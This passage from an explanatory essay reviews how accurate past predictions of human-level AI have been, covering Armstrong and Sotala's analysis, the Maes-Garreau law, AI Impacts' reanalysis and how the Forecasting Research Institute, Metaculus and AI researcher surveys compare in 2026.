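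Armstrong and Sotala attributed the experts' poor record to a lack of the quick, clear feedback that makes chess players and weather forecasters good at prediction. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no feedback until near the end of a career, so knowing a lot about programming doesn't help much in predicting the date. A twenty-year forecast is also convenient because it is close enough to justify funding the research now but too far off for anyone to check soon.

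Armstrong and Sotala also tested the writer Kevin Kelly's proposed "Maes-Garreau law", that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time for them to benefit. If this held for AI, the predicted dates should cluster around the year when each predictor would reach about 80. Armstrong and Sotala found no such clustering.

In the last year each forecast in the table allowed, Simon would turn 69, Minsky 70, Good and Clarke 84, Vinge 86 and Moravec 90. A reader might still suspect that they chose dates within their own lifetimes. But these ages use only one of Clarke's dates, and he would have turned 103 in 2020 and 163 in 2080, the years of his other forecasts. Most of the forecasters were also between 39 and 53 when they made their predictions, so any forecast of thirty or forty years was likely to fall in their old age.

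AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, went through the collection again around 2015. Its staff corrected entries and replaced the single year recorded for each statement with two, the latest in which the speaker still thought human-level AI unlikely and the earliest in which the speaker thought it likely. The distinction matters for a statement like Good's, which means that he thought the machine likely by 2000 but does not show whether he would have said the same of 1985.

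The new analysis confirmed that the Maes-Garreau law probably fails for AI, but contradicted the finding that different groups make similar predictions. People working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, by five to about sixty years, depending on whether the most or least optimistic members of each group are compared. Futurists were about as optimistic as the specialists in general AI. AI Impacts also found that public statements from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, but that Michie's survey was not. People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public, and the project estimated that this makes the median published prediction earlier than the median survey answer by less than a decade.

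The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser (2016), who examined past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70 per cent of the individual predictions came from three sources: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The cluster of predictions at around twenty years may therefore reflect views shared within a few social circles. Muehlhauser agreed that hopes for AI were most exaggerated from 1956 to 1973, but thought that later accounts had overstated how exaggerated they were.

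Neither analysis counts science-fiction writers as a separate group, so the collection gives no score for them. Scoring them would be hard because the categories overlap. Vinge, who wrote novels and taught computer science for decades, could be classed as an expert, a futurist or a writer. The closest result is the similarity between futurists and specialists in general AI, who seem to have been reading the same things.

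### Forecasts in 2026

Unlike Simon or Clarke, forecasters now usually give probabilities, answer questions whose terms are defined in writing, and repeat their forecasts every few months so that changes are visible. Many also answer questions that will resolve within a year or two, which gives them some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. This feedback helps less with distant dates. Mullins, in a retrospective study for Open Philanthropy, notes that earlier analyses had found technology forecasts less accurate beyond ten years, and more accurate when they rested on quantitative information.

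The answers still differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of the panel's members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

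The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so saying that they expect AGI in 2050 would be an overstatement.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build up a record, give much earlier dates. In July 2026 their central estimate was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a handful of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The standard for a general system includes a long, searching conversation test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Assembling the car is a hard robotics problem, but it falls far short of outdoing nine-tenths of the professionals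 in every office job.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, and their effect can be large. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the group gave even odds by 2047. It asked another group when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and that group gave even odds only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in the previous year's survey.

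The rest of the gap is real disagreement about how quickly the AI abilities of 2026 will spread to ordinary work. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On the other hand, the experts' date of 2050 is 24 years away, within the range where AI predictions have clustered since the 1960s, while the Metaculus date is only six years away and can be checked sooner.
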